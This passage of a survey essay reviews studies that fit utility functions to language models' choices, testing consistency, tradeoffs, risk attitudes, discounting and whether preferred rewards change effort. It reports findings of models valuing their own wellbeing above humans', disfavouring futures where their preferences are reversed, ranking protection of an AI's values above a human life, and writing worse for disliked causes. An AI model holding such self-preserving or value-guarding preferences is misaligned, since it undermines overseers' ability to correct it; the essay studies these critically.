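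The researchers also asked open questions, such as which one painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 36.6% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, 60% is far above chance, so the utilities do not depend entirely on the two-letter format. But both formats ask about preferences, and a model that has learned which painting people consider most precious will give that answer in both. The result is evidence that the two formats produce similar answers, and it doesn't establish that the model pursues high-utility outcomes during other tasks.

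The exchange rates attracted the most attention. For OpenAI's assistant GPT-4o, the fitted curves implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one life in Japan, and that about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. They also placed lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In further comparisons, which measured wellbeing in years of healthy life, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

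Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country over another if asked outright, but they consider its overall pattern of choices more revealing. The logarithmic curves usually fitted the utilities closely, and the researchers dropped any good whose curve did not. Still, a ten-to-one rate summarises many separate answers, and GPT-4o did not have to give anything up when it answered. The ambiguity described above also affects the rate, since a weak response to the number of lives would inflate it.

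They also fitted discount curves to choices between money now and money later, and used probes to estimate utilities from the models' activations. More capable models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, but these were again answers to hypothetical questions.

More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data explains this. Their experiments cannot test that explanation because they included no base models. All 33 models listed in the appendix are chat or instruction-tuned versions. Assistants from different companies also go through similar post-training, which could equally explain the similarity.

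### What a good fit establishes

A utility model always fits the choices within a single prompt, because softmax probabilities have the form of a random utility model. Buchanan and Foster prove that the match is exact when the noise added to the utilities follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If a prompt lists three outcomes and their labels have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking is transitive because it follows the order of those numbers.

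The important test is whether a model's choices in separate prompts are consistent. The network computes new logits for each prompt, and nothing in its architecture prevents a cycle in which it chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. In Buchanan and Foster's investment menus, Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers were transitive in 86% of the triples that could reveal a cycle, and each of the other eleven assistants gave transitive answers in at least 95%.

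A rate of preference cycles below 1% across 500 varied outcomes is a real discovery, because a network could in principle give an unrelated answer to each of the 124,750 pairs. Instead, 500 means and 500 variances predict most of the answers, so something in the model must connect its responses to different prompts. However, the choice of outcomes makes a low cycle rate easier to achieve. Almost everyone would rank a fall in global poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike, so a model can order most triples consistently without having settled any of the closer comparisons.

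A model's knowledge connects its answers to different prompts in the same way. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven assistants which of two American cities has the greater population, for every pair among 50 cities. They then fitted scores to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to Thurstone's but uses the softmax rule instead of the bell curve. New York gets a high score because the model has learned that many people live there, which is no evidence that it prefers New York. These data have the same mathematical form as choices between outcomes, so the fit cannot distinguish a scale of how good things are from a scale of how large they are. Using the word "prefer" in the prompt doesn't resolve this, because a model could answer by estimating what most people would say or what a well-behaved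 assistant ought to say, which are questions of fact about people and assistants.

Rewording the question does not remove this difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels or placed the questions after long software logs. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) found similar stability in GPT-4o's factual mistakes, which stayed the same whatever the phrasing or language of the question. But the model's answers often became inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. Giving the same answer to a reworded question is therefore a fairly weak form of stability, for both facts and preferences.

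The method can also fit utilities to a character that a model is simulating. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answer the same kind of question after a prompt that began with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. Without such a line, the utilities are those of the default character, usually the Assistant.

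### The same question in a different piece of writing

Trhlik and colleagues tested a subtler change than assigning the model a character, by having it make its choices during a writing task. They gave five assistants 50 of the outcomes, either with the bare question or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The researchers then fitted separate Thurstonian utilities for each context.

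The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Preventing deaths stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt. Outcomes moved more within these broad groups, and about 61% of them changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. Most of the instability concerned human life, animals and the model's own survival. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when asked the bare question.

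Exchange rates were less stable than rankings. Trhlik and colleagues measured them as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Rates between money and human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. For one pair in twenty the factor was above 38, but such extremes may be misleading because a small change in a denominator near zero changes the ratio greatly. Mazeika and colleagues instead solved for the amounts at which two goods are valued equally, so the factor of 2.47 can't be applied directly to the figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life.

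A simulator of many writers should behave roughly like this, since the people who write Reddit posts differ from those who write school essays. Trhlik and colleagues think the variation comes from pretraining, because they found it in models from three countries and with different architectures. But they tested only assistants, which might also have learned in post-training to adapt their judgments to the task.

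### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption. Besides the city populations, their seven assistants compared the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, judged which of two jokes was funnier, and chose which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

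Their test relies on a rule that follows if a model has a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item. If the model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time, because x and z are further apart than either of the other pairs. The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of this rule, and simulated the shortfall that random sampling alone would produce if a single ranking were correct. The real shortfall was larger for every model and task, even among answers to one version of the instructions with the options in one order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

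Such a cycle contradicts any single ranking. The rule also excludes some patterns of choice that contain no cycle, and a Thurstonian model can produce these when some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose x and y have mean utilities of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.25, while z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. The model picks x over y 92% of the time, y over z 63% and x over z 74%. These choices are consistent with ranking x first, y second and z third, but the rule requires the model to pick x over z at least 92% of the time. Some of the shortfall that Chawla and colleagues measured could therefore be compatible with the fits of Mazeika and colleagues, who let each outcome have its own variance.

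As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the mixture draws one ordering, with fixed probabilities, then either chooses by that ordering or, with some probability, chooses at random. It has the same structure as the predictor in the fruit example. To check whether the extra orderings captured a real pattern, they fitted the mixture to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas and little or no gain on populations and jokes.

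The number of orderings varied a good deal between models and tasks. The table gives the effective number of orderings for three of the assistants. This number is 1 if one ordering accounts for all the answers and 2 if two orderings account for half each.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
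| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |

Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives formed by text from millions of authors and feedback from many raters. The moral dilemmas fit this description best. In human answers to them, the most common ordering, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the most common human one.

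Different orderings don't always reflect different values, though. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three orderings for city populations. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York, while the most common one put it 41st. This is a confused belief about Denver rather than a value held by some group of authors. A mixture also doesn't explain all the inconsistencies. Gemma 3 12B broke the rule on half-lives more than a single ranking allows, but the fitted mixture had only one ordering there. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between related items could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

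The results are mixed on where preferences come from. If Kang and colleagues are right that post-training leaves one character in charge, an assistant should have one preference ordering. Gemma 4 31B has one for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes, and most of the other assistants have more than one for both. If mixtures of authors do survive in assistants, base models should show more orderings when they answer separate prompts, and fewer when the prompt includes their earlier answers. Chawla and colleagues did not test any base models.

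### Outcomes that get better by degrees

Philosophers have long objected that a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed list of choices, so finding one shows little. A more demanding test is whether the values behind the choices extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the original list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking that the versions ran from worst to best, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, twenty times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative.

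The level of the ladder clearly affected the language models' choices. A statistical model that used the level scored 92% at distinguishing choices for the ladder statement from choices against it, compared with 66% when the levels were shuffled. But on average, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never went down. Even a small dip counted as a failure, such as a language model choosing the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% of the time. When the language models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not happen because the models didn't know which version was better.

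This criterion is strict, because one dip in six steps is enough to fail. If dips occurred independently, a rate of about 8% per step would lower the pass rate to 60%. A smooth rising curve also fitted most of the results closely. The models' preferences generally followed the improvements but were unreliable in detail, which is easy to miss when the score for predicting held-out choices is high.

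Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with capability. Without reasoning, 25% of curves passed for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering helped all three, but Mini still did best. By contrast, Wang and colleagues studied assistants' choices of tasks and found the same trend as Mazeika and colleagues, with more capable models having fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Both findings can hold because the measures differ. A model can have almost no cycles among very different outcomes and still make mistakes when choosing between nearly identical versions of one outcome.

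Ajayi and colleagues included a base model, which is unusual in this literature. Only 10.1% of the curves from GLM-4.5 Base passed, compared with 79.5% for the assistant version of GLM-4.5 with reasoning turned off. This gap may overstate how much of the coherence comes from post-training, because the researchers scored the two models differently. They sampled the assistant's answers at a temperature of 0, where most models chose the same option nearly every time. That produces a flat curve, which passes. For the base model they used the probabilities of the answers, and a tiny dip at any step makes the curve fail. Another test checked whether a model's choices tended to favour an outcome more as the outcome improved. The base model showed a significant upward trend in 87% of cases, and the assistant in 79%.

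## Experiments that vary the amount or the price

A chooser can have a complete and consistent ranking without making any tradeoffs. Suppose someone always picks the option that saves more lives and uses money only to break ties. She can rank every combination of lives and money without cycles, but no sum of money will make her give up a life. To detect a tradeoff, an experimenter has to vary an amount and look for the point at which the choice changes, as with the commuter's train fare.

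Even a clear switch point could come from either weighing two goods or following a fixed threshold. A smoke alarm goes off when the smoke reaches a certain density, but it doesn't weigh smoke against anything. If a chooser is weighing two goods, its switch point for one should move when the other becomes more or less valuable. The commuter who pays up to £4 extra to save twenty minutes should be willing to pay more than £4 to save forty.

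### Hermit crabs and stated pain

Biologists use experiments of this kind to study whether animals feel pain. In one, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave electric shocks of different voltages to hermit crabs, which live in empty shells. On average, crabs abandoned high-quality shells at 17.7 volts and poor ones at 15 volts. A simple reflex would have the same threshold in both shells, so the difference suggests that the crabs weigh the shock against the shell on a common scale. In humans, pleasure and pain seem to provide that scale, for instance when people decide how much cold to put up with for money. Inferring feelings from a crab's behaviour relies on this analogy with humans, and the analogy is stronger for rats, whose brains are more like ours.

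*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted the design for language models, which have no body to shock. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximise points. In the pain version, the prompt adds that picking 3 will cause a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Picking 2 avoids the pain but earns one point less than picking 3. In the pleasure version, picking 2 brings a feeling of pleasure, on similar scales. Nothing happens to the model whichever number it picks.

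The researchers tested nine assistants available in 2024, fifty times at each intensity, at a temperature of 1. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 every time. For six of the models, the table shows the intensity at which the model began giving up the top score in most of its replies. "Always" means that it did so even at the lowest intensity, and "never" means that it kept the top score in most replies at every intensity.

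| Model | Pain, 1–10 | Pain, in words | Pleasure, 1–10 | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | moderate | never | never |
| GPT-4o | 3 | always | 5 | intense |
| Command R+ | 6 | very intense | 5 | intense |
| GPT-4o mini | always | always | always | mild |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | always | always | never | never |
| Llama 3.1 405B | never | never | never | never |

Some of the switches were sharp. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the three points in every run at pain levels 1 and 2, in 30% of runs at level 3 and in none at level 4. Other responses were less consistent. Command R+ gave up the point more often for level 1 pleasure (58% of runs) than for level 2 pleasure (24%). A model can also respond to pain without switching. Each extra level of numbered pain multiplied Llama 3.1 405B's odds of taking the top score by about 0.42, but the model still took that score in 68%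 of runs at level 10.

Keeling and colleagues think post-training for harmlessness explains why some models avoided pain at every intensity. Claude 3 Opus, which did so on the numbered scale, often refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", and said it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. Post-training for helpfulness may likewise explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up a point for pleasure, since the user had asked for points, which have no other value in the game. A model's switch away from points may therefore show how firmly it follows an instruction that would cause a stated harm, rather than how it compares two things it wants.

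The switch points also depended on how the prompt described the pain. GPT-4o accepted pain rated 1 out of 10 in 96% of runs but avoided "extremely mild" pain in 90%. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain almost every time but accepted "excruciating" pain in 98% of runs, perhaps because it did not interpret "excruciating" as the top of the scale.

The game also never varied the points at stake. Elwood and Appel varied the shells as well as the shocks, and varying the shells was the most informative part of their crab experiment. A model that weighed pain against points should accept more pain for 30 points than for 3. Without that comparison, the results cannot distinguish weighing from a fixed rule such as avoiding any pain above level 2.

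Keeling and colleagues conclude that some language models have detailed representations of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behavior. They leave open whether those representations motivate the model itself. A model might instead have information about how pain motivates people and use it when a task calls for imitating them. Even a state that did motivate the model might not feel like anything. The researchers judge that their results do not establish a realistic possibility that the models are sentient, but do strengthen the case for investigating it. They suggest examining the models' internals to decide between these accounts, as later researchers have begun to do.

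### Return against risk

Buchanan and Foster varied both goods. Each portfolio in their menus had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (the spread of returns around their average) between 10% and 55%. All twelve models were post-trained, so the "innate" preferences in the paper's title are those of the assistants as their developers released them. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the option labels directly for the seven open models and estimated preferences mainly from repeated answers for the five closed ones.

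To measure each model's attitude to risk, they fitted a standard formula from economics:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here V is the value of a portfolio, μ is its expected return and σ is its standard deviation, both in per cent. β is the weight given to risk. It would be zero for a chooser who cared only about return and negative for one who enjoyed risk. All twelve models had a positive β, which means they were risk-averse, but the estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

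Because of this difference, the formula gives each model a different switch point, the return at which it should choose a riskier portfolio over a safer one. Suppose a safe portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has a standard deviation of 25%. Qwen should switch to the risky portfolio once it returns 7.7%, and Ministral once it returns 13.7%. If the risky portfolio's standard deviation rises to 40%, Qwen's switch point should rise to 10.9%. The extra return required thus depends on the amount of risk, as it should for a chooser that weighs risk against return.

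These numbers are more trustworthy where the formula fits well. For the open models, it explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logits. It fit some closed models less well, scoring only 0.43 on a related measure for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Buchanan and Foster also checked that their method could recover a known risk attitude. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On menus that the copies had not seen in training, the method estimated these values as 0.000087 and 0.00456.

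Before treating any of this as a preference, they put the models through six tests of consistency. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the listed labels | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Splits its choices evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.00 for all |
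| Transitivity | Ranks three portfolios without a cycle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a plainly inferior third joins the menu | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Continuity is the test most closely tied to tradeoffs. The researchers took a portfolio that the model liked less than a reference portfolio and changed its return and risk in small steps until it became one that the model liked more. The model's preference should switch at some step, and this happened with every model.

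The models did worst when the two portfolios were identical. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58 to 42, while Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same label almost every time. To separate this label bias from the preference between portfolios, Buchanan and Foster showed each menu twice, swapping the portfolios' labels the second time. Suppose the logit of label A is 5 higher than that of label B when A stands for portfolio X, and 1 higher when A stands for portfolio Y. Half the difference between these two numbers, 2, is the advantage of X over Y, and half their sum, 3, is the advantage of label A over label B.

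The scores for monotonicity, transitivity, continuity and independence use the corrected numbers. In this example, the corrected numbers clearly favour X, but the model would usually answer "A" in both orders. Buchanan and Foster report that, in practice, position determined the choice only when the portfolios were identical.

### Why the order can hold while the strength shifts

A model prefers whichever option has the higher logit, and the size of the gap determines the strength of the preference. The independence score measures changes in that strength. A model would score 0.12, as Gemma 4 did, if the inferior third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Odds of 300 to 1 in favour of X might fall to 20 to 1, and the model would still choose X almost every time. But odds of 3 to 1 might become 1 to 5, which would reverse the choice. A model can therefore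 rank portfolios with hardly any cycles and still have an unreliable exchange rate.

Models also differ in how strongly they respond to a given difference in value. Buchanan and Foster capture this with a second number, κ:

log-odds of A over B = κ(V_A − V_B)

At a temperature of 1, the log-odds equal the gap between the two logits. Gemma 4 has a κ of 1.48, and Llama 3.1 8B has a κ of 0.039. If one portfolio is better by 2 units of value, or about two percentage points of return, Gemma picks it 95% of the time and Llama picks it 52% of the time. Two models could have all the same switch points and still differ this much in how reliably they choose.

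The difference in scale makes the independence scores hard to compare. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.92, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.16 in the log-odds. Dividing by its small κ gives about four percentage points of return. Gemma's shift was about 2.7, but dividing by its much larger κ gives only about two points. These conversions are rough, since the scores are averages over many menus, but they suggest that Llama scored well partly because all its preferences were weak. In a side experiment that supports this, Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama to the same β with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

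All of these results come from single-token answers, so they show what a model favours before reasoning about the choice. Reasoning might change how much weight the model gives each factor or remove some of the inconsistencies.

### Money now or money later

Mazeika and colleagues used a similar method to study patience, again with post-trained models. They offered a choice between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices to find the later sum at which the model was indifferent between the two options. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year values money a year away half as much as money now.

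They compared two ways this value could decline. With exponential discounting, each month of delay removes the same proportion of the remaining value. With hyperbolic discounting, the value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If both curves reach one half after a year, the hyperbolic curve is much higher after five years.

| Delay | Sum worth $1,000 now, exponential | Sum worth $1,000 now, hyperbolic |
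|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 years | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 5 years | $32,000 | $6,000 |

A hyperbolic discounter can switch its choice when both payments are delayed by the same amount. On the curve in the table, it prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, because the later sum is worth only $750 to it now. But it prefers $1,500 in five years to $1,000 in four, because these are worth $250 and $200 to it now. An exponential discounter would take the earlier payment both times.

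GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved as models became more capable. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the more capable models resembled people more closely. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the models they included.

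The experimenters varied both the sum and the delay, so they could see how the switch point moved, which the game with pain and points did not allow. But a model could produce the hyperbolic shape without any attitude to time, simply by adding a fixed amount for each month of waiting, as in simple interest. The hyperbolic column in the table rises this way, by $1,000 a year. Compound interest would produce the exponential column.

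### Outcomes that improve step by step

Returns, delays and pain ratings are all numbers. Ajayi and colleagues mostly avoided numbers in their ladders by asking for changes in quality, such as an excellent generator instead of a poor one, rather than changes in quantity, such as five generators instead of one. Comparing a ladder with one of the 30 other statements gives a curve of seven win rates. For example, a model might choose the ladder statement 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time as the statement improves.

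The one small dip makes the model's curve fail the strict test, which the researchers call strict monotonicity. Trend fit is a less strict measure. It finds the closest curve that never goes down and calculates how much of the variation that curve explains. Here, the closest curve has 49% at both the fourth and fifth steps and explains more than 99.9% of the variation. The researchers also used the individual answers to test for an ordered trend, checking whether the model chose the better versions more often than chance would explain. The model's results would easily pass that test.

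Across 16 model configurations, the average trend fit was 0.932, and 77.2% of the curves had a significant ordered trend. On average, only 59.5% of the curves were strictly monotonic, with a range from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

A model can score high on the strict monotonicity test without weighing the options carefully, because flat curves pass. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so it could rank first on that test and last for ordered trends, at 58.0%. A flat curve may be sensible, since even the weakest version of a very good outcome can beat a trivial alternative. But a flat curve has no switch point, so it provides no evidence of a tradeoff.

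Flat curves also make the results on reasoning harder to interpret. All three GPT-5.4 models showed higher strict monotonicity and fewer ordered trends when they reasoned before answering.

| Model | Strictly monotonic, without reasoning | With reasoning | Ordered trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
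| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |

Reasoning helped Nano, the smallest model, the most, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it. The decline in ordered trends suggests that some of the improvement came from flatter curves rather than finer judgments. Reasoning did not help every model, and for GLM-4.5's assistant version it lowered the share of strictly monotonic curves from 79.5% to 70.7%.

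Model size mattered less than might be expected. Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, may make the small model more consistent than the larger one, but they did not test this.

GLM-4.5 Base is the only base model in any of these four studies. Its trend fit of 0.964 was among the highest, though few of its curves were free of dips. Training on prediction alone can therefore make a model's choices follow how good an outcome is. A predictor of human writing should behave this way whether or not it has preferences, because most people prefer the better generator. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that each ladder changes a single property, so no version of an outcome gets better in one respect and worse in another.

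### Noise, knowledge of people or arithmetic

Pure noise cannot explain these results, because a model that answered at random would not go from accepting pain in every run to refusing it in every run within two steps of a scale. Ajayi and colleagues reject the more plausible suggestion that models have real preferences with some noise around them, because the models usually gave firm answers rather than wavering around 50%, and because their failures clustered by subject. Without reasoning, 68% of the curves about life and species were strictly monotonic, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models are faithfully reproducing human disagreements about religion and freedom.

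Neither reason is strong. The researchers sampled the assistants at a temperature of 0, so a small disturbance in the logits can look like a firm change in preference. Noise should also affect choices more when the options are close in value, and close options may not be equally common in every subject. The subject scores are also based on very few ladders, with one for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

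Knowledge of how people make tradeoffs explains more. Risk aversion and hyperbolic discounting are common in humans, and a network that predicts human writing should learn them. Seven of the nine models in the pain and pleasure game avoided pain more than they sought pleasure, which Keeling and colleagues think could reflect Western ideas about moderation in the training text. But the models' risk aversion differs almost fourfold, which we would not expect if they all simply reported what a typical investor would do. Post-training might account for the differences by making each Assistant resemble a different sort of investor. One test would be to ask a model what most people would choose from the same menus. If its own switch points consistently differed from its estimates for other people, knowledge of typical behaviour could not be the whole explanation.

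When every option comes with numbers, a particular concern is that a model could choose by arithmetic. It could divide each portfolio's return by its standard deviation and pick the higher result, which is close to a method taught in finance textbooks. A portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% would score 0.6 and beat one with 12% and 30%, which would score 0.4. This rule would pass the tests of monotonicity, transitivity and continuity perfectly. But every model that used it would have the same switch points, so the twelve models can't all have been using it. The numbers in the prompt don't determine how much return should make up for a given risk, so whatever sets that rate must come from the model.

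In the pain game, the worded scale is a partial check, because it gives the model no digits for intensity to calculate with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched on both scales, which is evidence against a rule based on digits, while GPT-4o switched only on the numbered one. A better check would be to describe the same pain as 30 out of 100 instead of 3 out of 10. A model that responds to the intensity should switch at the same intensity either way, while one that responds to the size of the number should switch at a much lower intensity when the scale runs to 100.

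## Whether measured preferences change what models do

People who want a promotion usually work harder when good work will earn them one. To test whether language models behave similarly, an experimenter can find out which outcomes a model ranks highly, then promise it one of them as a reward for good work on an unrelated task. If the model wants that outcome and can improve its work when it has a reason to, it should do better work than when it is promised an outcome it ranks low.

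### Offering a model what it prefers

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman published such a test in June 2026, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Seven post-trained models first ranked outcomes about religions, countries, animals and policies through forced choices, and utilities fitted to those choices predicted 94% of held-out answers. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top of the animal outcomes and saving one cockroach near the bottom. Zhou and Ackerman then used the ranked outcomes as rewards.

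The models then did four writing tasks: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. One prompt asks for an essay of 250 to 400 words arguing that cities should replace some street parking with bike lanes. It says that judges will compare essays on this topic, and that if this one wins, a sponsor will pay for a project that saves 60 giant pandas. That reward is from the top third of the model's ranking. A second prompt is identical except that it offers a reward from the bottom third.

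Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the rewards, and could declare a tie. Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner, and the win rates exclude ties. Texts written for a high-utility reward won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The rate ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts. Zhou and Ackerman also checked each of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the preferred reward did not reliably improve the writing in any of them.

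### Why the controls matter

This result could also occur if the models were unable to write better on request, the judges missed differences in quality, or the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three further comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

| Prompts compared | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility reward against low-utility reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
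| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful reward against no reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the second comparison, both prompts included a promise to fund treatment at a children's hospital, and one added that the work was extremely important and that the model should use all the care and effort it could. This plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the difference. The essays grew by about 17 words and the incident reports by about 66, and a separate model rated the arguments in the essays as deeper.

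The harmful rewards included research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. After Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, the remaining texts were worse than texts written for no stated reward, so a reward named in the prompt can affect quality. But they chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poor writing could be a milder form of refusal. None of the controls shows that a model will work harder for something it wants, because the plea is an instruction and "world-class" describes a better writer.

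### Is the test fair?

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's online account of the experiment, objected that the models could probably tell that the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful rewards appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and that in their written reasoning the models took the scenario at face value much more often than they expressed suspicion. But a model could react to the word "bioweapons" without believing in the sponsor, which weakens the first reply. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which might have encouraged them to disregard the reward. However, the original choices were hypothetical too. If a hypothetical panda affects a model's answer to a forced choice but not its essay, the preference influences only a narrow range of behavior.

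To check whether the models were already writing as well as they could, Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for high-utility rewards with the children's hospital texts, which had lost easily to texts written in response to the plea for effort. The high-utility texts won 48.6% of the time, so the models had room to improve. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays also made no difference.

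The rewards may have been too similar in value to make a difference, though the researchers found no reliable tendency for win rates to rise with the gap in utility. Each extra unit of the gap multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.03, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.14. At the top of that interval, a gap of four units, close to the largest in the data, would raise a 50% win rate to about 63%, so the experiment doesn't exclude a moderate effect for the largest gaps.

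Among the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the high-utility reward won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces this to the policy outcomes. The models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, but they wrote no better for policies they ranked high than for an unspecified reward. A model's dislikes may therefore affect its work more than its likes do.

The most serious objection is that effort is a poor measure of a model's preferences. People save their effort for things they care about because effort is tiring, but a language model has no obvious reason to hold back. On standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, even a strong plea for effort didn't raise scores, apparently because the models already do their best. On the writing tasks, however, they did not do their best, even when a children's hospital was at stake. The study didn't test people, so we don't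 know whether they would write a noticeably better essay about bike lanes to save pandas than to save a cockroach.

### Doing the task one chooses

Choosing what to work on is a more natural way for a preference to affect behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested twenty post-trained assistants, which had to start on whichever task they picked. To measure dislike of tedious work, they offered a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. Assistants might choose the short version just to write less, so the researchers also compared tedious tasks with creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, that needed equally long answers. Most assistants still showed a dislike of tedious work.

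This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. The correlation of 0.58 among the nine that did not reason could be due to chance. The models may have been avoiding mistakes rather than tedium, since sorting 160 words gives a model more chances to make a mistake, while a metaphor has no single right answer.

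Wang and colleagues had each assistant write twenty essays on anything it liked. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. The researchers then used a language model to infer questions that would elicit such writing, and mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from Quora. Nearly every assistant preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of real questions, including troubleshooting and relationship advice.

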